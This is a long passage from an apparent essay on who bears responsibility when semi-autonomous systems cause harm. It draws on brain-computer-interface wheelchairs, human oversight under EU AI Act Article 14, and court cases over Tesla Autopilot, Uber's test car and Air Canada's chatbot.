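One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Much of the blame fell on the control-room operators, who had let the reactor lose cooling water through a valve that was stuck open. But a light on their panel had gone out, which suggested that the valve had closed. The light went out when the signal to close the valve was sent, whether or not the valve closed.

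The experiments with two drivers and with loan teams help explain how somebody could end up in this position. The hacking experiments show that it isn't inevitable, since participants put less blame on a user who had given an innocent instruction and was nowhere near the crime. The people most at risk are probably those at the controls when something goes wrong, using a machine whose contribution is hard to see. Ana fits this description almost perfectly. Witnesses might be more sympathetic towards her because she is disabled, but that is a guess, since none of these experiments included a BCI or a disabled user.

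The idea of a crumple zone also involves more than psychology. A manufacturer has an interest in describing an accident as the user's error, and it may be the only party that can read the log. Calling somebody a crumple zone also implies that they got more blame than they deserved. To judge whether they did, we need to know what they controlled and what they knew, which a survey of how much people blame them doesn't measure.

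### What people say about BCI users

Schmid and colleagues surveyed people in Germany and found, in Coenen's summary, strong support for the view that users are responsible for what they do through a BCI, and that these are still human actions. Since users tend to disown failures, Schmid and colleagues argue for coherent rules on who is responsible. That seems sensible, because without them users could find out only after an accident that other people see their actions very differently than they do.

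But we may not learn much about Ana's case from opinions about the general one. Someone can agree that users are responsible for their actions and still think the turn wasn't one of Ana's actions. Surveys also go out of date quickly. Nijboer and colleagues asked 145 BCI researchers about ethical issues, including liability, at a 2010 conference, long before the copilots of the UCLA experiment.

Some people have the opposite worry, that others won't hold them responsible enough. *Using brain-computer interfaces* (Kögel, Schmid and colleagues, 2019) describes a study in which 15 people who already had brain stimulators discussed a future version that they could control through a BCI. One concern was that others might hold the device responsible for what its user did or said. Being excused for everything can be insulting, and someone who is never blamed may not get much credit either.

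### Blame given and blame deserved

People still hold developers causally responsible when an AI plays the leading part, which Carro and Lagnado call notable given the talk of a responsibility gap. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that people's readiness to hold the human responsible could help prevent such gaps, though they warn that it could be unfair. But people can easily blame somebody who doesn't meet the conditions for responsibility, as when passengers stranded by fog shout at the airline's desk staff. If anything, a strong urge to find a culprit fits Danaher's prediction that people will keep looking for one when nobody deserves the blame.

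These experiments also couldn't have detected a responsibility gap very well. Participants in the bank study couldn't answer "nobody" on the sliders. Participants in the hacking study could have given everybody a zero, but they read about developers who had carelessly skipped safety tests or ignored the results, so even people who believe in responsibility gaps would say somebody was to blame. A better test would describe a harm that occurred even though the designers and the user had all taken proper care, and would let people say it was nobody's fault.

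The results might matter more to someone like Tigard, who regards responsibility as a flexible social practice. If practices help to settle who is responsible, what people actually do matters. But the practice would have to be reasonably stable, and these judgements change with details that have little to do with what the person did. In their last study, Carro and Lagnado described the same AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Average blame for the user who only asked for money was 28 points, compared with 50 when the AI was described as a single system. The user gave the same innocent instruction in both versions, so the two figures can't both be what the user deserved.

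## Can human oversight keep a person responsible?

Designers and lawmakers can put a person in charge of the machine before an accident happens, in the hope that this person will prevent most harm and can fairly answer for the rest. Ana may not have had this role, even though she was sitting in the chair and watching where it went. She didn't choose the copilot's turn, and it isn't clear that she could have stopped it.

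### Two tests of control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, in which campaigners and governments wanted people, not algorithms, to control decisions to kill. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that policymakers and engineers had no detailed theory of what the phrase meant. They propose two necessary conditions, adapted from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility. Being present isn't enough, because somebody whose whole task is to push a button by reflex when a light comes on may have too little information and too few options to control anything.

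The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. If the reasons or facts had been different, the system would have behaved differently. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It got the answers right by detecting snow in the background, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

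Ana's chair has a similar fault. It would have started the same turn whatever she wanted, and it usually takes people where they want to go because most people in that corridor want the door. It also did not respond to the bystander, since the wheels would have followed the same path in an empty corridor.

The chair can pass the tracking test without always obeying Ana, because the relevant reasons can belong to designers or lawmakers. For example, it could refuse her order to run somebody over. But then somebody has to decide whose reasons are relevant. The maker could say that the copilot tracked the reasons of its designers, who wanted to get most users through doors quickly. That aim surely matters less than the safety of a person standing in the way, but the test relies on this moral judgement and can't supply it.

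The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its effects. In Ana's case, it is difficult for the same person to meet both requirements.

| Person | Do they understand the chair? | Do they see that others may hold them responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | She knows how it usually drives, but not how strongly it favours doors | Yes |
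| Her clinician | Knows how well the decoder reads Ana, but perhaps not how the copilot guesses | Perhaps only for fitting the chair and training her |
| The maker's engineers | They chose the prior and could test its effects | Not if they assume that the driver answers for the steering |

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an army in which the programmers know a weapon's limits but leave the moral decisions to the commanders, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Since nobody both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use, they think there is arguably a responsibility gap.

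However, the condition requires only that somebody be in a position to understand. The engineers could have tested the chair beside a door, and they could have realised that people would hold them responsible for the result. On this reading, the chair meets the condition and the engineers are at fault for not thinking harder. This seems the right reading for assigning blame, because otherwise engineers could escape responsibility by never considering the matter. But it is too lenient as a standard for design. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent the harm, and engineers who could have thought about it but didn't won't prevent it.

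Users also have a duty to check the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot whose aircraft can swerve by itself to avoid a collision. Before take-off, the pilot should check, or have someone else check, whether the system will allow the right response in an emergency. A pilot who skips this check may be responsible for a later crash, even if nothing could have prevented it once the emergency began. But pilots have to rely on engineers and inspectors, and responsibility can pass back to those who did their part badly. Designers have a duty to make the check reasonably easy.

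Ana could have driven past a few doors with a friend standing beside each one. That might have revealed a strong pull to the right, but not a fault that appeared only after an unlucky decoder reading, or one introduced by a software update the next day. Her clinician could have run a more systematic test if the maker had told the clinic what to look for.

### Giving the user a veto

Clausen, Fetz and colleagues (2017) proposed that every semi-autonomous system controlled through a brain-computer interface (BCI) should include a veto that lets the user stop an output the machine has chosen. One robotic hand let users override it with deliberate eye movements. Clausen and colleagues argued that a person who failed to use an available veto could be liable, just as a driver may be responsible for failing to brake.

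A veto therefore protects bystanders but exposes the user to more blame. The added blame is fair only if the veto works, and Clausen and colleagues say that safe use depends on how reliable the veto signal is and when it can reduce the risk. A stop command sent through the BCI has to pass through the same noisy decoder as every other command. *On Error-Related Potentials During Sensorimotor-Based Brain-Computer Interface* makes this point about "backspace" options in brain-controlled spellers. The 2007 wheelchair software ranked the intended direction highest at most 64 percent of the time. If it read a stop command no better, more than a third of Ana's attempts to stop would fail the first time. Ana could avoid this problem by using eye movements for the veto, but some people with complete paralysis can't move their eyes.

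An observer also cannot tell whether a veto failed or the user never attempted one. Clausen and colleagues suggest a recorder that continuously stores the device's settings and signals, which could help distinguish malfunction from misuse. They acknowledge that it would invade users' privacy and arguably discriminate against them, because nobody collects such records about people who move their own arms.

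### Previews for speech

A veto is most likely to work for speech, because a device can show the user a sentence before speaking it. The implant that Card and colleagues tested does this, and their participant could correct the draft with his gaze or a brain-controlled cursor.

The preview takes time. At his average of 56 words a minute, a ten-word sentence takes nearly 11 seconds, so a pause of about two seconds before the voice starts is tolerable. Natural conversation runs at about 160 words a minute, according to *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*. At that speed the same sentence takes less than four seconds, and a two-second pause would make it about 50% longer. As decoders get faster, users will probably be more tempted to turn the preview off.

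### Is there time to stop a movement?

Suppose Ana's chair is moving at one metre a second and the bystander is 1.5 metres away when it starts to turn. Ana has 1.5 seconds before it reaches the bystander. If she reacts in a quarter of a second, which is roughly what a healthy adult needs to press a button when a light comes on, the device still has to detect her command.

The 2007 software took two readings a second. Waiting for three identical readings, as Douglas and colleagues' robot did, would take up to three times as long as waiting for one. For an implant, we can estimate the delay from the system in *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* (Gontier, Hockeimer and colleagues, 2026), which counts nerve signals in 20-millisecond steps and smooths the counts with a 440-millisecond filter. The smoothing delays any sudden change, so we allow roughly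 0.44 seconds for it.

| How the chair detects "stop" | Ana's reaction | Detection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalp recording, one reading | 0.25 s | up to 0.5 s | up to 0.75 s |
| Scalp recording, three identical readings | 0.25 s | up to 1.5 s | up to 1.75 s |
| Implant | 0.25 s | about 0.44 s | about 0.7 s |

With three readings, the command can arrive after the collision, but with one it arrives in time to brake, provided the decoder reads it correctly. The implant does slightly better. Every row assumes that Ana reacts within a quarter of a second, which is optimistic. The start of an unwanted turn is harder to notice than a light coming on, because it looks like the ordinary wobble of a noisy decoder. If Ana took a full second to notice the problem, even the implant would leave her less than a tenth of a second for braking.

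The chair could instead announce each turn and wait a second for her to object. That would work at a door, though she might find it tedious after many turns. It can't work for every small adjustment in a continuous movement, because the device makes many of them each second. A robotic hand that waited for approval before catching a falling cup would be too late.

It is also doubtful whether people can cancel an intention that a device has already decoded. Someone about to speak can ordinarily think better of it and stay silent, but a decoder may respond to brain activity that comes before this last chance to hold back. The user then has to form a new intention to stop, and the device has to detect it while carrying out the first. Before his prosthetic arms finished pushing his rival off a skyscraper, Barry would have had to notice that the device had misread his plan.

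### Letting the brain object automatically

People's brains produce a characteristic response when they notice a mistake, and a device can monitor for it without waiting for a command. When electrodes on the scalp record this response, it is called an error-related potential. Schmidt, Blankertz and Treder (2012), in *Online detection of error-related potentials boosts the performance of mental typewriters*, used it as an automatic veto in a speller. They detected the signal with 89.1 percent accuracy in eleven people, whose spelling became 49 percent faster on average.

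A speller makes one choice at a time, so the software can check for a reaction after each choice. Continuous movement is harder because an error can begin at any moment. Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz (2019), in *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials*, had 15 people steer a robotic arm with their right hand and unexpectedly halted it in 30 percent of the trials. Their system detected 70 percent of the errors. Its true negative rate was 86.8 percent, so it raised false alarms in about 13 percent of the cases without an error.

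Suppose Ana's chair had the same rates and made 5 wrong turns in every 100. It would catch three or four of the wrong turns, but it would also stop during 12 or 13 of the 95 correct ones. More than three-quarters of its stops would be unnecessary. Those unnecessary stops might be acceptable in a corridor, but not on a level crossing.

Slowing a device is less disruptive than stopping it. Gontier and colleagues cut a cursor's speed to 30 percent of the decoded value whenever a classifier detected an error, and tested this with three people who had brain implants. One improved on every measure. Another reached more targets but didn't steer straighter, and the third, who already rarely missed a target, improved on only some measures. The brain activity began to change at least 80 milliseconds before the cursor started moving away from its target, perhaps because the users could already see where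 it was heading. The device can therefore respond sooner than if it had to wait for a deliberate reaction. But the classifier makes mistakes and needs recalibrating every day.

Similar signals might help with speech. *Error encoding in human speech motor cortex* (2025) reports that a speech implant could identify its own errors with up to 86 percent accuracy, and that brain activity differed between displayed words with the wrong sound and those with the wrong meaning. Such a device might have flagged "hug" when Leon was trying to say "hit". Other signals arrive too late for steering. *Insular error network enables self-correcting intracranial brain-computer interface* used responses from the insula, a region deep in the brain. Gontier and colleagues note that one such system analysed half-second stretches of data from about a second after the error.

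Researchers also have to make sure they are detecting the error and not something that accompanies it. In *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency* (2026), participants pressed a button on error trials but not on correct ones, so the movement may account for part of the signal.

An automatic correction doesn't give Ana a veto she could be blamed for not using, because she can't decide to produce an error signal. She can't be at fault if her brain fails to produce one or the classifier misses it. The engineers decide how strong the signal must be before the chair slows down, and they have to justify that choice.

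### Watching a machine that is usually right

A user must be paying attention to veto an action deliberately. In *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) review problems that arise when people work with AI in fields such as medicine, journalism and defence. They argue that people whose job is reduced to passive monitoring become complacent and lose track of the situation. People may also ignore warnings that come too often, and detailed explanations can overload them until they accept the machine's output. The review collects existing findings and adds no new measurements, so it is better evidence that these problems occur than of how often they occur.

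The riders in Xu and colleagues' wheelchair trial seem to have caught most of the software's mistakes, but they may have stayed alert because it made so many and each run was short. A user would have far less reason to watch a chair that made one dangerous mistake a month.

A late handover is even worse, because a person who has been looking elsewhere when the machine meets a problem and passes them control has to work out what is happening before choosing what to do. People may still blame the supervisor, who can then become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Prosecutors in Arizona, for example, charged the safety driver of a self-driving test car that had killed a pedestrian.

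Supervisors may also let errors through for good reasons. Card and colleagues' participant left many visible mistakes uncorrected, probably because most of the sentences were close enough and fixing them would have taken effort. This is sensible in conversation, but the same habit could be expensive for a user approving a bank transfer.

AI agents make the problem worse because they take so many steps. Suppose Priya's agent asks her to approve 200 steps while it tidies the shared drive. Reading each request properly takes 20 seconds, so reviewing them all would take more than an hour, and the agent would save her little or no time. If she spends two seconds on each, she finishes in under seven minutes but gets used to approving everything. She could then easily approve a request to delete the interview recordings, because it looks like the other 199.

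We can call Priya careless, but whoever designed the approvals could have predicted this. An agent that asked only before doing something irreversible might interrupt her three times, and she could spend a minute on each request. The developer would then have to decide which steps count as irreversible, and would be responsible for the ones it left out. The requests would also have to be informative, because she couldn't tell from "Remove old files?" that one of the files is the only copy of a colleague's work.

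If several agents share the job, Priya could also approve a step that looks reasonable without knowing that it depends on an earlier agent's error. Ahmed and colleagues describe this risk.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act turns human oversight into a legal duty for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with measures that suit the risks, the context and the system's autonomy. The provider can build the measures in or specify them for the organisation that deploys the system. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

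- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Systems that identify people remotely from their faces or bodies need additional oversight. Two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, though there may be exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

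None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the high-risk rules will still cover AI-enabled medical devices, starting on the later date. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, so a chair like Ana's could be used for years without having to comply.

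Article 14 covers much of what a supervisor needs, but it fits some devices awkwardly. It refers to people assigned to oversee a system, which describes a hospital employee better than a woman using her own wheelchair. A safe halt is easy to imagine for the chair, but harder for the stimulator of Leentjens and colleagues' patient, who was bedridden whenever it was off. Overseers who know they tend to over-rely on a machine may still lack the time or energy to check its work. The article also doesn't settle who is to blame when an overseer misses something.

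### When is it fair to blame the overseer?

An overseer deserves blame for failing to prevent a harm only if they had enough time to act. That time should start when a reasonably attentive person could have noticed the problem, not when the machine went wrong. Being reasonably attentive doesn't require watching a reliable machine for eight hours without a lapse.

Overseers also need to know the system's weaknesses and what it is doing now. Ana's clinician can't be expected to correct a bias towards doors that the maker never disclosed. If the maker had disclosed the bias but the clinician had never opened the document, the clinician could bear some responsibility for failing to correct it.

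Authority over a system requires more than the technical means to override it. A bank employee who may reject the software's decisions, but has to explain every rejection to an irritated manager, has less authority in practice than in their job description. Someone who can stop the system only by breaking an instruction has even less.

Finally, the person must have a workable alternative. Ana can usually stop her chair and wait. Leon's device sometimes picks the wrong word, but he can't reasonably give up speaking to avoid that. A patient whose doctors offer a choice between mania and immobility has no good way to override the stimulator.

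All four come in degrees, and so does the blame. People can also be responsible for lacking one of them, as when a driver skips epilepsy medication and then has a seizure at the wheel. If Ana turned off a preview because it annoyed her, the lack of warning doesn't excuse her. But if her veto took up to 1.75 seconds to work and the collision came after 1.5 seconds, she isn't to blame for failing to stop in time. The designers who chose the three-reading rule could have calculated that delay before they sold her the chair.

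## How have courts divided fault between people and automated systems?

The most useful court cases to compare with Ana's involve cars that, like her chair, are controlled by both a person and a computer. The cars and the chair can both hurt someone who never agreed to the risk. Many of these cars record what the driver and the software did, which gives courts something close to the log that an investigator would want from the chair.

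A court can reasonably expect more of a driver than of Ana, because a driver can press a brake pedal that nearly always works, while Ana has to stop her chair through a decoder that may misread her. A driver can also turn the assistance off and still get home.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which kept the car in its lane and controlled its speed. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles an hour on roads like this one, so McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it.

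The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The car went straight through and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries.

Judge Beth Bloom set out the evidence in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm and never applied its emergency brakes. About 1.65 seconds before the impact, Autopilot shut itself off and displayed an alert. At 62 miles an hour, the car travels about 46 metres in that time, roughly its braking distance, so the alert came too late to prevent a collision. But McGee admitted that he would have had a clear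 view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at that speed, whereas Ana had a second and a half.

While McGee was pressing the accelerator, he controlled the speed and Autopilot controlled the steering. That makes their contributions easier to separate than Ana's and her copilot's, which combined in the same turn. Even so, the two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the automatic brakes.

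### Could the driver be the only cause?

Benavides's family and Angulo settled with McGee separately and sued Tesla. Tesla asked Bloom to rule in its favour before trial, arguing that McGee alone had caused the crash. McGee had told the police that he looked down and ran the stop sign. He accepted that obeying signs was his job even with Autopilot on, and that nothing had prevented him from stopping. One of the plaintiffs' own experts conceded that McGee could have dropped his phone and crashed without Autopilot.

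The plaintiffs replied that Tesla's design had made this kind of carelessness more likely. Tesla told drivers in its manual to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let them turn it on elsewhere, including on Card Sound Road. The plaintiffs said General Motors already geofenced its system, restricting it to the roads it was meant for.

They also criticised how the car dealt with inattentive drivers. In the three months McGee had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and turned Autopilot on again. Tesla had recorded this misuse but had not given him extra training or significantly restricted his access. On his last drive, he had been locked out once and was one warning away from another lockout.

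Bloom let the jury decide. She held that an injury can have several legal causes if each is substantial, and that there was enough evidence against both McGee and Tesla. Under Florida law, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a foreseeable way. Plaintiffs can also prove a defect by showing that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Under either test, a maker has to allow for some carelessness by its customers, and it was unsurprising that McGee took his eyes off the road after 23 lockouts.

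The plaintiffs claimed that Autopilot had made McGee complacent and that he would have paid more attention without it. Replaying the car's log of commands with Autopilot off could not have tested that claim. If the simulation kept his foot on the accelerator and his eyes on the floor, the car would still run the stop sign and Autopilot would look harmless, but the simulation would have assumed that he behaved the same way without it. Mary Cummings, another of the plaintiffs' experts, conceded that it would be speculative to say whether he would have used his phone without Autopilot.

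The better evidence came from federal regulators, who had investigated many crashes and concluded that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it without doing enough to keep them attentive. This finding is stronger evidence about drivers in general than about McGee. Courts can accept this limitation because civil plaintiffs only have to show that their account is more likely true than not.

### Warnings and advertisements

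Tesla had warned its customers at length, instructing them in the manual to watch the road and never to depend on Autopilot to avoid a collision, but McGee had not read the manual. In Florida, customers who haven't read a warning normally can't win a claim that it was inadequate, since better wording would have made no difference to them. There is an exception if the manufacturer's fault kept the customer from reading the warning, and the plaintiffs argued that Tesla had made the manual hard to access by supplying it only in electronic form.

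Bloom also let this claim go to trial. She found that the messages on the car's display were closer to instructions than to warnings, because they told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but not what could happen if they didn't. A blunter message might not have done much to change the behavior of a driver who had ignored 23 lockouts, but Bloom left that question to the jury.

One Tesla commercial stated that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Two days before the crash, Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought that the car could drive itself. There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial, and he did not think Musk's claims had affected his decision to buy the car. Bloom still considered the company's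 statements because a manufacturer need not warn of obvious dangers, and whether a danger is obvious depends on what a reasonable consumer would believe.

McGee testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would keep him in his lane and avoid crashes. Bloom compared him to a ship's captain who is responsible for the voyage but believes that the first mate can take over safely. A person can sincerely accept responsibility for a machine and still be wrong about what it will do. For example, if a clinician told Ana that she was responsible for her chair, she would still not know that it pulled towards doors. The engineers who call the AI in a brain-computer interface a "copilot" might consider what the word led McGee to expect.

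Bloom dismissed the claims of negligent misrepresentation and defective manufacture before they reached the jury, according to WSHB, a law firm that represents defendants. The firm describes Tesla's marketing as one of the trial's two main issues, because the plaintiffs used it to argue for punitive damages.

### From a third of the fault to $243 million

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. Under this approach, which courts call comparative fault, jurors divide responsibility for a harm into percentages, and the judge uses them to calculate what a defendant owes. In a motion filed after the trial, Tesla (2025) gives the total on the verdict form as $129 million. Singleton, a plaintiffs' law firm, reports the same amounts for the victims.

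| Who received damages | Losses found by the jury | Tesla's 33 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's parents | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Total | $129 million | $42.57 million |

The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate anyone. This brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million.

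Tesla's 33 percent does not measure physical causation, and neither does the arbitration weight in Ana's chair. The crash would not have happened if McGee had looked up, and the jury accepted that better design or warnings by Tesla could also have prevented it. The percentages must therefore also reflect how badly jurors thought each had behaved. Because the jury gave Tesla a single figure, we can't tell how much of it was for the roads, the lockouts or the warnings.

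The split is consistent with Awad and colleagues' experiment, in which people blamed the human more than the machine when both made mistakes. But McGee's mistake was so serious that jurors might have given him most of the blame even without this tendency, and $200 million in punitive damages is not lenient towards the manufacturer.

It also mattered who was hurt. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and in most states a driver who was 67 percent at fault would recover nothing, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment Opinion* reports that an earlier jury had cleared Tesla completely in a case where the driver had been drinking. So the same design fault could cost a company $43 million if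 it hurts a bystander and nothing if it hurts the customer. That rule would be harsh for users of brain-computer interfaces, who often bear the consequences of the device's errors.

Jurors can divide fault only among those listed on the verdict form. McGee could receive a share even though he had already settled and was not a defendant at the trial. In a lawsuit over another Tesla driver's death, Trellis' *Special Verdict Form* lists Tesla and Caltrans, California's transport department, among those who could receive a share. The shares had to add up to 100 percent. Ana's share could be too large if nobody put the copilot's designers on the form, as with the sliders in Nyilasy and colleagues' bank study.

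### The appeal

In February 2026, Bloom refused to set the verdict aside. Insurance Journal reported that she said the evidence more than supported it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858). The appeal was still pending in July 2026, when several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla.

Tesla still mainly argues that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. It says that its car met or exceeded the industry standards of 2019, and that no car then on sale would have stopped while the driver was pressing the accelerator. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups add that a car that brakes for hazards outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing and cause a rear-end collision. They warn that verdicts like this one will discourage companies from offering safety features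 at all.

The point about braking is a good one, but the plaintiffs did not need to win on that issue. Their expert, Alan Moore, testified that any one of several changes would have prevented the crash, including geofencing and a week's suspension of Autopilot after three lockouts. Neither of those would make a car brake for obstacles that aren't there. Both would also have left Autopilot available to attentive drivers on highways, which weakens the claim that liability would deprive the public of a safety feature. It is harder to say whether either change would have stopped McGee, and Tesla's case seems strongest on that question.

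Tesla also objects to some of the evidence the jury heard, including Musk's statements, other accidents and the company's handling of the crash data. Tesla says Bloom had already rejected the accusation that it withheld or destroyed data in bad faith. A similar dispute could easily arise over Ana's chair if its maker held the only readable copy of the log.

The punitive damages may be more vulnerable than the finding of fault. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns to limit such awards, argues that they require misconduct close to criminal manslaughter, while the claims against Tesla required no proof of fault. It adds that Tesla complied with industry standards, took steps to reduce misuse, and was less to blame than the driver. In 2025 a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, and Tesla says the federal courts have to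 follow that decision.

Even if punitive damages are allowed, Florida normally caps them at three times the compensatory award. Tesla calculates the cap from its own $42.57 million share, which gives $127.7 million. Three times the full $129 million would be $387 million, well above what the jury awarded. Tesla argues that using the full sum would be absurd because a company with 1 percent of the fault for a $300,000 loss could then owe $900,000 in punitive damages. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to apply the cap if it doesn't overturn the verdict, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). If Tesla won only on the cap calculation, it would still owe about $170 million.

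Higher courts may get few chances to decide these questions, because companies often settle the cases first. Tesla did so again in September 2026, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026).

### When only the person faces charges

Criminal courts decide whether the accused is guilty and don't divide fault into percentages. A company's contribution may get little attention if prosecutors haven't charged the company.

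In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. The car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Federal investigators named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, and also criticised Uber for poor safety procedures and weak supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

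In December 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light and hit another car, killing two people. Prosecutors charged the driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with vehicular manslaughter. He pleaded no contest and received probation.

Vasquez and Aziz Riad were the obvious defendants because Uber employed Vasquez to watch the road and take over, and Aziz Riad was legally the driver. Their roles are a good reason to hold them responsible for not watching, but they don't settle the company's part, since neither plea required a court to decide how well the system had kept its driver attentive. McGee's case shows that the two kinds of proceeding can have very different outcomes for the same driver. The police only cited him for careless driving, but the civil jury gave him two-thirds of the fault for a death.

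### "You could have checked"

Companies whose software gives people information have tried a different way of passing responsibility to the user. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims case that a tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024, the airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip, but another page of its website said that he couldn't. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on that page. The tribunal also understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

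The tribunal rejected both arguments. The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of that website against another. The airline had to pay Moffatt about 800 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. In June 2026, a German court rejected a similar defence from Google, which had argued that users can check its AI summaries themselves.

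These decisions are more consistent with the verdict against McGee than they may seem. McGee only had to look up, and he knew that watching the road was his job. Moffatt had no particular reason to doubt the airline's own chatbot, and a customer who had to verify every answer would gain little by asking. Failing to check counts against a person more when checking is easy and they have some reason to do it. If Priya's agent asks her to approve 200 steps, its developer can't fairly defend itself by saying she could have read them all.

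### Britain's attempt to move responsibility in advance

American juries divide fault after a crash, but the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles part of the question beforehand. Regulators can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling it or watching the road in case they need to intervene. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, then becomes responsible for how the vehicle drives, and regulators can fine the company or withdraw the authorisation.

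Some authorised vehicles will still need a person who can take over, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge. While the self-driving feature is on, this person is generally immune from prosecution for offences that arise from the driving, such as speeding or running a red light. They remain responsible for other matters, such as insurance. If the car needs them to take over, it must issue a clear demand and give them time to respond. They lose the immunity when that time runs out, whether or not they have taken the wheel.

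Under an earlier law, from 2018, the insurer pays victims without waiting for anyone to prove who was at fault if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

None of this would have protected McGee, because Autopilot required him to watch the road. But the 2024 Act also makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way that could confuse people about whether it can safely drive itself without supervision, so a company can't advertise a car as self-driving and then argue in court that the customer should have been driving. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027, so British courts have yet to test it.

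The Act depends on knowing whether the person or the system is driving at any moment. This is reasonable when a car signals and counts down before handing over control. But Ana and her copilot were both steering throughout the turn, so there was no handover at which responsibility could have passed between them.

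## How would the law treat harm done through a brain-computer interface?

There seem to be no reported judgments about injuries caused by a device that its user steered with brain signals, so lawyers have to work out the answer from rules that legislators and judges made for punches, car crashes and faulty appliances. Suppose the collision broke the bystander's hip. Prosecutors might consider charging Ana with a crime, and the bystander might sue her for negligence or sue the chair's maker for selling a defective product.

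### Can there be a criminal act without a bodily movement?

A conviction normally requires a guilty mind and a criminal act. The act requirement stops the state from punishing people for their thoughts. Lawyers usually understand an act as a willed movement of the body, so a convulsion doesn't count. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, defines an act as a bodily movement.

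A BCI output can fail the test for the opposite reason. If Bob does decide to punch Alex with his robotic arm, he wills the punch but his body stays still. Liv (2021), in *Neurolaw*, concludes that such an action fails the test and that lawmakers have reason to update their definitions. Liv thinks it would be unfair for criminal liability to depend on whether someone used their body or a BCI to commit the offence.

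Courts can sometimes avoid the problem by looking at an earlier movement. In *People v. Decina* (1956), New York's highest court allowed the prosecution of a driver who had killed four children during an epileptic seizure. He didn't will the seizure, but he had chosen to drive knowing that he had seizures. A BCI user who asks a carer to switch on the device has also made a willed movement, by speaking.

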